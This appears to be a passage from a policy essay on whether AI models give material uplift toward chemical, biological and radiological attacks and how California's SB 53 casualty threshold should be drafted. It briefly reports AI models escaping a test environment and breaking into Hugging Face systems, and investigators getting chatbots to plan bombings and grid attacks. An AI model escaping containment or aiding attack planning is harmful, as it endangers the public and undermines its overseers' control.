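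A list of well-known attacks also understates how often plotters lacked skill, because people who could not make a weapon never carried out an attack. Of the 89 biological plots in the database, 66 never led to the use of an agent. Police stopped some of them and some plotters lost interest, but others presumably could not do the science. AI advice would matter most in plots that lack only the skill, and the public record contains very little about them.

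### Help with knowledge and planning

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift in AI safety research as an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. Measuring it requires comparing people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet.

Test scores for the models are easier to get, and they are now high. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the best model scored 43.8% on the original version, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the company's new model 52% on the text-only questions of a later version, compared with 21.1% for experts.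 Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the company's supervision. But a high score shows only that the model can answer an expert's well-formed question. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use that knowledge. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a series of hard problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, a bit more than three times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. The beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

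Some of this evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written questions. On one long virology problem, both groups received the main published paper, and the group with AI did no better (53% against 58% without it). The task had other flaws, including a missing instruction, but the result is weak evidence that AI helped largely by finding and explaining published work. If so, part of the uplift might fall under SB 53's exclusion for public information.

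Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial of attack planning with 527 non-experts who knew a little science. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants wrote plans for a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used only web search, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and others used the model on a second day to improve a plan they had written without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

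The researchers called uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological plans met that standard. After developers retrained the model and tightened its content filters, the radiological uplift no longer met it in a second round of tests.

This trial bears on how the fifty-casualty threshold applies to "expert-level assistance," a phrase in SB 53. Graders rated the AI's instructions as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, yet neither group of plans showed material uplift. A model can therefore give expert-level assistance that makes little difference to the user. Under SB 53, a developer would still have to ask whether the assistance materially contributed to the risk, and these results suggest that it often would not.

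Technical experts who graded the AI-assisted chemical plans gave them, on average, an 11% chance of releasing the agent and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties. They evidently thought that almost any successful release would hurt a hundred people, whereas about one in twenty past releases has done so. The scenario involved a large public event, which explains part of the difference, but the experts probably still overestimated how likely a release is to cause mass casualties.

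Reflection AI ran a smaller planning trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education spent five hours writing a plan to recreate a virus from a past pandemic. Half used Beam as their only source, and half used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. The company concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helped.

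One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The company treated this score as an outlier that makes the average unreliable, which is statistically fair. But it may be the most important result in the trial for judging the danger, because an attack needs only one capable user. A median of zero doesn't show how common such people are.

### Beginners in a laboratory

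The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models of the time with the companies' safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

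Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show an effect. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a slight hindrance, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

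Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions, and the models of 2025 mostly gave written instructions. The models also made mistakes when recommending DNA fragments and supplies, and a beginner could seldom spot these errors.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The tasks proved much harder than experts and experienced forecasters had expected when they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. With so few successes, the researchers calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones are considerably better at biology.

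In other ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project or hide what they were doing.

Chan and colleagues conclude from the literature as a whole that uplift is real but mainly affects work at a computer, while physical skill remains a substantial barrier. They also cite a dissenting analysis, which argues that researchers have exaggerated the importance of hands-on knowledge and that current models can accurately guide a user through the recovery of a live virus. Hong and colleagues tested a related but different question, whether beginners can follow such guidance successfully. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of late 2026, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

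Laboratory robots may reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot followed AI-written instructions and assembled DNA correctly. An attacker would still need access to such a robot, so the technology would help someone inside a well-equipped institution sooner than someone working at home.

### The people the trials left out

Hong and colleagues accepted only people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone who had finished a relevant degree, because such people could already plan an attack without a model. Excluding trained people makes sense if the worry is that AI will turn ordinary people into attackers, but most people who have tried to make biological weapons on any scale had some training.

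Aum's chief biologist was a virus specialist who worked with bacteria. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in one field may use AI to bridge gaps in a neighbouring one, which is the help he needed. A trained scientist would also ask better questions than a beginner and recognise bad answers more easily. If Aum had existed in 2026, the relevant trial of AI assistance would be one with biology graduates working outside their speciality.

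The type of attacker matters too. Chan and colleagues argue that lone attackers mainly gain information from AI and still have to do all the physical work themselves. Organised groups can combine that information with several people's skills and a shared laboratory. Insiders are a separate worry because they can get past the checks that keep outsiders away from dangerous material. These distinctions are inferred from the evidence, not tested in a trial comparing the three, but they fit the historical cases well. Aum was a group, and an insider probably sent the anthrax letters.

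### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed assessments. In 2025 it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude without its safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). In their comparison of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios are only rough estimates because the groups were so small.

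When Anthropic released Opus 4, it activated stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. It went further in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, judging that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

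Anthropic called that second judgement "much less clear" for the previous version, Mythos 5, than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It described the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, as limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

A known weapon can pass the fifty-casualty threshold, as sarin did in Tokyo. For SB 53, the finding about people with basic training therefore matters more than whether a model could help invent a new weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* goes further and states that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". That would make it hard to rely on SB 53's exclusion for public information, or to argue under the FRONTIER Act that the assistance was publicly available.

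These statements describe what the models can do, but the public versions have safeguards that block dangerous biology requests. These reduce the risk from ordinary users but would do less to prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model. Developers also assess the risks of their own models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, recommends that Anthropic use larger trials with human participants and independent risk assessments. Outside checks would be useful because a company has commercial reasons to play down the danger, but may also gain from presenting its models as extremely capable.

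Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", partly because comparable open-weight models already offer similar help. That comparison is a sensible way to judge whether another release adds danger, but it does not match SB 53's exclusion, which covers only information available from a source *other than* a foundation model. A developer subject to the law cannot rely on that exclusion merely by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Reflection AI's argument might still help to show that its own contribution was not material.

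### Cases in which people used a chatbot

Real cases are less informative than the trials, because investigators rarely establish how much difference a chatbot made. Police in Las Vegas said in January 2025 that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning. The attack used explosives, and nobody but the attacker died.

In November 2026, a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given his estranged wife detailed help with a plan to poison him. KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) mentions a police investigation. Neither the lawsuit nor the investigation establishes that the allegation is true. Even if it is, the plan had one intended victim, far below the fifty-casualty threshold.

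The same month, police raided the flat of a man described as a "doomsday prepper" in Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026). The raid forced the evacuation of 80 properties. This case also involved a suspected bomb, and the chatbot's role appears in the headline as a question.

Federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four popular chatbots to help plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid, according to Meyer (2026), *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*.

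These cases show that some people ask chatbots for help with violence and that safeguards can fail. They are poor evidence that AI makes CBR attacks deadlier, because none involved a release that hurt many people. They also do not rule out such attacks, since an attacker who used a model successfully might leave no sign of it.

### Obstacles that advice does not remove

Sceptics can point out that attackers usually lacked more than information. They also needed materials, equipment, a place to work and enough time without interference. Aum had all of these for years, and its biological attacks still failed. A lone attacker with a good chatbot would have the advice Aum needed but few of its resources.

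Attackers also risk detection, because buying unusual supplies or asking for help can attract attention. Gupta and colleagues cite figures showing that the authorities recovered the material in 19 of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials. These figures exclude thefts that went unnoticed, so the real recovery rate may be lower. Police may act too slowly to stop a plot, as they did before Aum's subway attack.

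AI can also mislead an attacker. When participants with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the internet group. An attacker who was sure of a wrong answer could spend months on something that would never work, as Aum probably did with its anthrax.

Perhaps the best sceptical argument is that few people want to carry out such attacks. Even with plots included, the specialist database averages about 17 events a year worldwide. A model can make a willing attacker more capable without increasing the number of people who want to attack. However, some people who wanted to use these weapons may have given up because the work looked too difficult, and AI could change their minds. The number of such people is almost impossible to know.

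These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon let ordinary people cause a pandemic, but they are less reassuring about attacks that cause fifty casualties. Attackers with little expertise have already passed that number with salmonella, chlorine and rat poison, at least on the broad reading, although AI advice would add little to attacks that simple. The help would be more clearly "material" in difficult attacks, but those are also the most likely to fail for other reasons. The statute probably best fits attacks of intermediate difficulty, in which the attacker has some training and a workable plan but makes mistakes that an expert could correct. Aum's sarin programme is the closest historical match.

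### Why a low past toll does not make a large one unforeseeable

Terrorists' CBR attacks have nearly always killed fewer than fifty people, but the usual result of an attack doesn't show the range of results it could have. The record would therefore not support a developer who argued that a worse attack was unforeseeable.

Suppose that a planned attack has a 5% chance of causing 2,000 casualties and a 95% chance of causing ten. Its expected toll, which is the average over many such attacks, is:

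0.05 × 2,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 100 + 9.5 = 109.5

The expected toll is more than twice the threshold, yet 19 out of 20 such attacks would end with ten casualties. Someone who looked only at past results would probably see a series of failures, because the chance that ten attacks all end with ten casualties is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of at least one large attack passes 50% after 14 attacks and reaches 90% after 45.

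None of the 23 known uses of a biological agent in Gupta and colleagues' figures caused at least 100 casualties. If each had carried a 5% chance of doing so, there would still have been a 31% chance that none did. Even a 12% chance per attack is just about compatible with the record by the usual standard of statistical significance. This calculation treats the attacks as alike and independent, which they were not, and many were probably too crude to hurt a hundred people under any circumstances. But 23 attacks are too few to rule out a serious danger from the next one.

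SB 53 requires a risk to be both foreseeable and material. A result can be foreseeable even if it has never happened, provided that a reasonable person would recognise it as possible. After Tokyo and developers' own published warnings, it would be hard to argue that a model helping to cause more than fifty casualties was unforeseeable. The past record is better evidence about whether the risk is material, because it helps to show how likely a large attack is. Anthropic (2026) kept the words "foreseeable and material risk" in its June proposal for a federal framework, so the same distinction would matter there.

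The statute does not tell developers to calculate an expected toll, and they should not rely on one alone. In the example, the expected toll exceeds fifty whenever the chance of the large result is above about 2%, but nobody can estimate the chance of a rare attack precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 3%. An expected toll also treats a small chance of a disaster as equal to the certainty of a moderate attack. A court could simply ask whether a 5% chance of 2,000 casualties is material. It very probably is, since few people would accept such a chance in any other setting.

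A developer has to judge how much its model adds. Suppose AI advice raised the chance of the large result from 5% to 7%, roughly the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. The expected toll would rise by about 40 casualties, to 149, but 93 attacks in 100 would still cause ten casualties.

An increase of that size would be very hard to detect in the historical record. By the direct count, about three attacks per decade pass fifty casualties on the broad reading. If AI multiplied that number by 1.4, there would be about four, but chance alone often shifts such a small count by one or two. A clear change could take many decades to appear, so developers will have to judge the risk mainly from trials and from what their models can do.

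## Ways to write a threshold that captures attacks like these

SB 53 requires developers to plan for attacks that could exceed fifty casualties and to report any attack that did so with their model's help. The exact number matters little for planning, because nobody can predict an attack's toll closely enough to distinguish forty casualties from sixty. It matters far more for reporting, because officials then have an actual count.

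California may revise the wording soon. A 2026 executive order tells state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition of the incidents that developers must report, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the research institute LawAI. The order is partly about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach caused no physical damage, and LawAI argues that SB 53 will often miss such events.

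### A lower number

The simplest change would be to replace fifty with a smaller figure. The table shows which of the best-documented attacks each figure would add to those that already meet the threshold.

| New threshold | Added on the strict reading | Added on the admission reading | Added on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 | None | The Dalles | None |
| More than 20 | Possibly Matsumoto | The Dalles, possibly the anthrax letters | Anthrax letters |
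| More than 10 | Matsumoto, anthrax letters | The Dalles, anthrax letters, possibly London | Anthrax letters, possibly London |

With a threshold of ten casualties, the anthrax letters would count on every reading of "serious injury", although they killed only five people. The attack in The Dalles would still not count on the strict reading, because too few of its victims were in danger of death. Only a threshold of one would clearly include the polonium poisoning in London.

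SB 53 applies one casualty threshold to weapons, to crimes that a model commits without supervision and to loss of control, so lowering it would widen all three. A legislature could avoid this by giving CBR weapons their own threshold, but a lower one would still cover many more attacks. About 30% of chemical and biological attacks would cause more than ten casualties, and 14% would cause more than fifty, according to the power law that Clauset and colleagues fitted to such attacks. Both figures rest on only nineteen attacks.

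Any numerical threshold also excludes attacks that fall just below it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked about a federal proposal with the same figures, saying that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently aren't a problem. A threshold of ten would be open to the same criticism over nine deaths.

### A definition of "serious injury"

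Defining "serious injury" would settle more of the disputed cases than a modest change in the casualty number. A drafter could borrow from the workplace-safety provisions of California's own Labor Code, which count an injury as serious if it requires a hospital stay for something other than observation or diagnostic tests. Amputation, the loss of an eye and serious permanent disfigurement also count.

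That wording would deal with the main weakness of the admission reading, which is that it counts people whom cautious doctors keep overnight only for observation. Tokyo would very probably still meet the threshold, because 493 people were admitted across the city. Matsumoto would become uncertain. Its total is 65 if all 58 hospital patients count, but if fifteen of them stayed only for observation, the total would fall to fifty and the attack would not meet the threshold. The Dalles would still fall short, with at most 45 admissions on the published count.

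The Labor Code's list fits nerve agents poorly because they can damage nerves without disfiguring anyone. An AI law would need to add lasting loss of function and state whether psychiatric injury counts. It would also need a time limit for diagnosing injuries. A one-year limit would let a developer know fairly soon whether an attack had passed the threshold, but it would exclude most cancers from a radiological release and some of the lasting harm that doctors found in Tokyo survivors.

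A definition that covered any injury needing treatment would include The Dalles and probably the chlorine bomb at Taji. It would also be hard to defend, because it would count fifty people treated for sore eyes as a catastrophe.

### Clean-up, lost use and lost business

A short amendment could state that "damage to, or loss of, property" includes the reasonable cost of decontamination and the value of a building while nobody can use it. No more of the past attacks would meet the threshold as a result, since even the damage from the anthrax letters would probably stay well below $1 billion.

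The amendment would matter more for a dirty bomb, because a developer could no longer argue that a contaminated but structurally intact building is undamaged. The word "reasonable" would exclude the cost of needlessly strict cleanup.

Lowering the dollar figure would be a better way to capture the anthrax letters. Their clean-up would cost nearly $600 million at today's prices, so a $500 million threshold would include them.

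Counting lost business would also capture the anthrax letters, if the Postal Service's forecast of its lost revenue was right. But lost business depends heavily on fear, as in Sandia's dirty-bomb scenarios, so a nearly harmless release could count as catastrophic because tourists stayed away. It would be better to leave lost business out of the property test.

### Linked attacks

California's legislature could restore the words "scheme, or course of conduct" that it dropped from an earlier draft. A court could then add up the victims of several releases by the same attackers.

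Adding up the casualties from separate releases would make a large difference for campaigns of small attacks. The Syrian government's chlorine attacks would meet the threshold on deaths alone, and so would the chlorine bombings in Iraq if blast victims counted. Matsumoto would meet it on the strict reading if a court combined it with Tokyo. The result would not change for the anthrax letters or The Dalles, because their usual totals already cover both mailings and both waves.

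The drafter would have to decide where a campaign ends. An insurgency can last for years, and if all its attacks counted toward one total, almost any armed group would eventually pass fifty casualties. Counting only attacks by the same people within twelve months would still cover both Aum's sarin attacks and the Iraqi bombings. The law should also require a common plan. Otherwise a developer might have to add together unrelated crimes by thousands of users of the same model.

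### Intended or plausible harm

Attackers sometimes cause far less harm than they intended. A test based on intention would include Aum's anthrax spraying in 1993, which hurt nobody, and the salmonella poisonings, which were a rehearsal for making thousands of voters ill.

Intention is a poor guide to danger, though, because attackers may be wrong about what their weapons can do, as Aum probably was about its anthrax. A test based on plausible harm would instead use the harm a competent expert would have expected. The anthrax spraying would not meet the threshold if the expert knew the strain, but a plan to release high-quality sarin on a crowded train would, even if the bags never leaked.

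SB 53 already asks developers to look ahead in this way when they plan. The change would also make them report to the state any failed attack that could have caused more than fifty casualties. LawAI recommends that California require reports of near misses, but warns that rules which depend on a developer's judgement create legal uncertainty. It suggests listing observable events wherever possible and using the developer's opinion only as a catch-all. Plausible harm would fit that catch-all better than the main definition, since experts can disagree widely about what a failed weapon might have done.

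### Rules that depend on the weapon

American criminal law mostly defines these crimes by the kind of weapon involved rather than the number of victims. Three sections of Title 18 of the United States Code, the main federal criminal statute, use such means-based rules.

Section 2332a makes it a crime to use, threaten or attempt to use a "weapon of mass destruction", but the weapon need not be able to kill many people. The definition covers weapons meant to kill or seriously injure with toxic chemicals, any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous levels of radiation. It also covers ordinary bombs and grenades. A jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev under this section for the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed three people. The crime does not require that anyone die, though a victim's death can raise the penalty.

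Section 175 prohibits making, acquiring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, so a person can commit the crime long before any release. Section 229 does the same for chemical weapons. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the person has it for a permitted purpose, such as research or farming, and the type and quantity suit that purpose. Both sections also apply to certain people who knowingly assist.

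A means-based rule in AI law would cover almost every attack in the record, including the anthrax letters and the London poisoning. If threats counted, it would cover the caesium in the Moscow park. It would also remove the need to count injuries, argue about blast victims or decide whether two mailings are one incident.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Bond v. United States* (2014) illustrates the problem with a rule that has no threshold. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, whose wording seemed to cover her conduct. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime, and contrasted it with assassination, terrorism and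 acts that could cause mass suffering. The justices in effect read a rough sense of scale into a statute that didn't mention one.

An AI law without a casualty threshold would also cover many minor attacks, because many recorded chemical attacks involved only acid, tear gas or pepper spray. A drafter could exclude common irritants and keep SB 53's requirement of expert-level assistance. That would remove many minor cases, but the law might still cover a poisoner with one intended victim.

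The reporting burden would be small, because START's specialist database records about eight CBR attacks or attempted attacks a year worldwide, and a model will have contributed materially to only some of them. But if developers had to plan for every foreseeable poisoning as a catastrophic risk, they might block many ordinary questions about medicines, pesticides and cleaning products.

LawAI proposes a version that avoids most of this difficulty. Developers would have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, if it fell within one of the categories SB 53 already lists, including CBR and nuclear weapons. The fifty-casualty figure could stay in the definition of catastrophic risk, so the duty to plan would not change. Of all the changes to the text, this one seems to offer the most benefit with the fewest drawbacks. A state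 would want to know about an AI-assisted nerve-agent attack even if it put only one person in hospital.

### One death under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already has a reporting rule of this kind. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track "serious incidents" and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one person's death or serious harm to one person's health. Serious harm to property or the environment also counts, as do certain disruptions of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights.

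The London poisoning would meet this definition because one person died. The attack in The Dalles would meet it once one victim became seriously ill, and the clean-up after the anthrax letters might count as serious harm to property. Contaminated soil like that in Goiânia is harder to fit into SB 53, but this definition would probably cover it because it mentions the environment. As under the American laws, these incidents would count only if a model had contributed. "Indirectly leads to" is probably easier to meet than SB 53's "materially contribute".

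The European rule also has gaps. According to LawAI, the Act's drafters wrote the definition for AI systems, products built for particular uses, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, whereas SB 53 includes intangible property. The duty may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and has never put on the EU market. An attack that hurt nobody and damaged nothing, such as Aum's anthrax spraying, would probably not count, although LawAI wants the duty to cover some near misses and increases in CBR and nuclear risk.

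The comparison with California is also partly misleading, because the two thresholds serve partly different purposes. In Europe, one death is enough to require a report. California uses its threshold of fifty casualties to define which dangers a developer must plan for, as well as some of the incidents it must report. A legislature could require a report after one death, as Europe does, without calling every death a catastrophe.

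### The case for fifty, or for more

Criminal law already covers people who carry out smaller attacks or knowingly help with them, and those who want to keep the threshold at fifty can point to this. But a developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model does not knowingly help anyone, which leaves a gap in criminal law that SB 53 partly fills.

A better argument against a low threshold is that it could include ordinary harms. Some people who use chatbots will commit crimes. If a law treated each poisoning or small explosion as a catastrophe, developers would spend time on events that police already handle, and might give less attention to the rare plan that could kill hundreds.

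Some developers use far higher figures in their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths as an example of a catastrophe. No attack by a terrorist group in the record clearly reaches either level, and Halabja is the clearest example of a state attack that does. These figures are weak evidence of where a legal duty to plan or report should begin, because companies revise the documents often and wrote the figures to decide which capabilities need their strongest safeguards.

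The right number also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. A ban on release needs a higher bar than a duty to write a report. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53. *thoughts on sb 1047* says the bill would in practice have banned the open release of models with hazardous capabilities, and that this was reasonable if the bar for "hazardous" was set appropriately. For weapons, the bill used the phrase "mass casualties" and gave no number, so a court would have had to supply one.

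The political argument for fifty is that a legislature that insisted on ten might fail to pass any law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had made little progress while more modest ones became law.

The statute already partly addresses the concern that fifty is too high. Catastrophic risk covers what is foreseeable, so a developer must plan for attacks like the salmonella poisonings or the anthrax letters if a similar one could reasonably hurt more than fifty people. This does not help with reporting, which depends on harm that has already happened, and it is an even weaker answer where a law lets the government act only once the danger is imminent.

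### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

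The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and no other department or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and examine the developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

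The draft took its figures from California's SB 53, where they determine what a company must plan for and report. In the draft they would also limit when the government could stop a model. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would also have had to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar".

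The word "imminent" could exclude an attack like Aum's. In 1993 Asahara told his followers to develop sarin, and expert advice would have helped them most then, when no attack was close. By the morning of the subway attack the danger was imminent, but blocking a model would have achieved nothing because the sarin already existed. A court could avoid this result by deciding that a model poses an imminent risk for as long as it is able to help any user. The draft's critics doubted that judges would read the word so broadly.

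Much of the criticism concerned the court procedure. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

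Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized the rules for letting evaluators certify themselves without meeting any government standard. He expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework, the set of proposals behind the draft. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign some of them at random. It also suggested exploring a licensing system, which the draft lacked.

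The third dispute was about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. According to Hashim, the draft would have displaced the three state laws on frontier AI, much as the FRONTIER Act would. It went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, another critic, argued that a law that overrides the states should at least create federal rules that can change over time. The draft gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe.

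Hashim praised the draft for improving on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security and its treatment of models that escape containment or automate AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. He said that the company had taken the thresholds directly from California law, that they did not free developers from liability, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz thought the complaints that the thresholds were too high were valid, and had been valid before. He called the original figures a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher, and argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had since shifted the balance toward lower ones.

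Cimino compared the proposed court process for blocking a model to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards, and said the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, and he wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument when a model is actively helping someone prepare an attack, since even a fast hearing may come too late. Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable, and a short emergency block that lapsed unless a judge confirmed it would partly meet both concerns. Anthropic's June framework had listed that option.

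The company promised a specific rewrite only on preemption. Cimino called the draft's wording on preemption "not precise enough" and said a revision would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He said the draft already left child protection, whistleblower laws and state liability law to the states. The company had not released new text when Stanciuc (2026) reported the promise on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

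### A sarin attack under the draft

The draft's list of weapons drew much less comment than its court procedure. According to Reuters, the draft allowed a block only for risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It omits chemical and radiological weapons. Anthropic's June framework also omits them, since its four priority risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.

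Under that list, a model that helped someone make sarin would fall outside the weapons trigger even if the attack killed thousands, as the one on Halabja did. The other two triggers would not apply either if the attacker had only asked the model for advice and received an answer. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls, but Reuters reports that it barred every department except Commerce from suspending a model. Export controls might still be available, because Commerce administers many of them.

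Anthropic's framework explains this choice by its focus on harms that are severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI-assisted attackers in the near term. Anthropic expects the list to change. An engineered disease could spread and kill far more people than any gas, so it makes sense for a company worried about millions of deaths to start with biology.

That reasoning fits poorly with a threshold of fifty. In the direct count, all ten attacks since 1990 that passed, or probably passed, fifty casualties on the broad reading used chemicals. The main biological attack to pass, the salmonella poisoning in The Dalles, did so only on the same reading. A dirty bomb is also among the likelier ways to cause $1 billion in property damage. A list limited to biological weapons would have been easier to defend if the draft had set its threshold at thousands of deaths, but with a threshold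 of fifty casualties it leaves out chemical weapons, which have most often caused that much harm.
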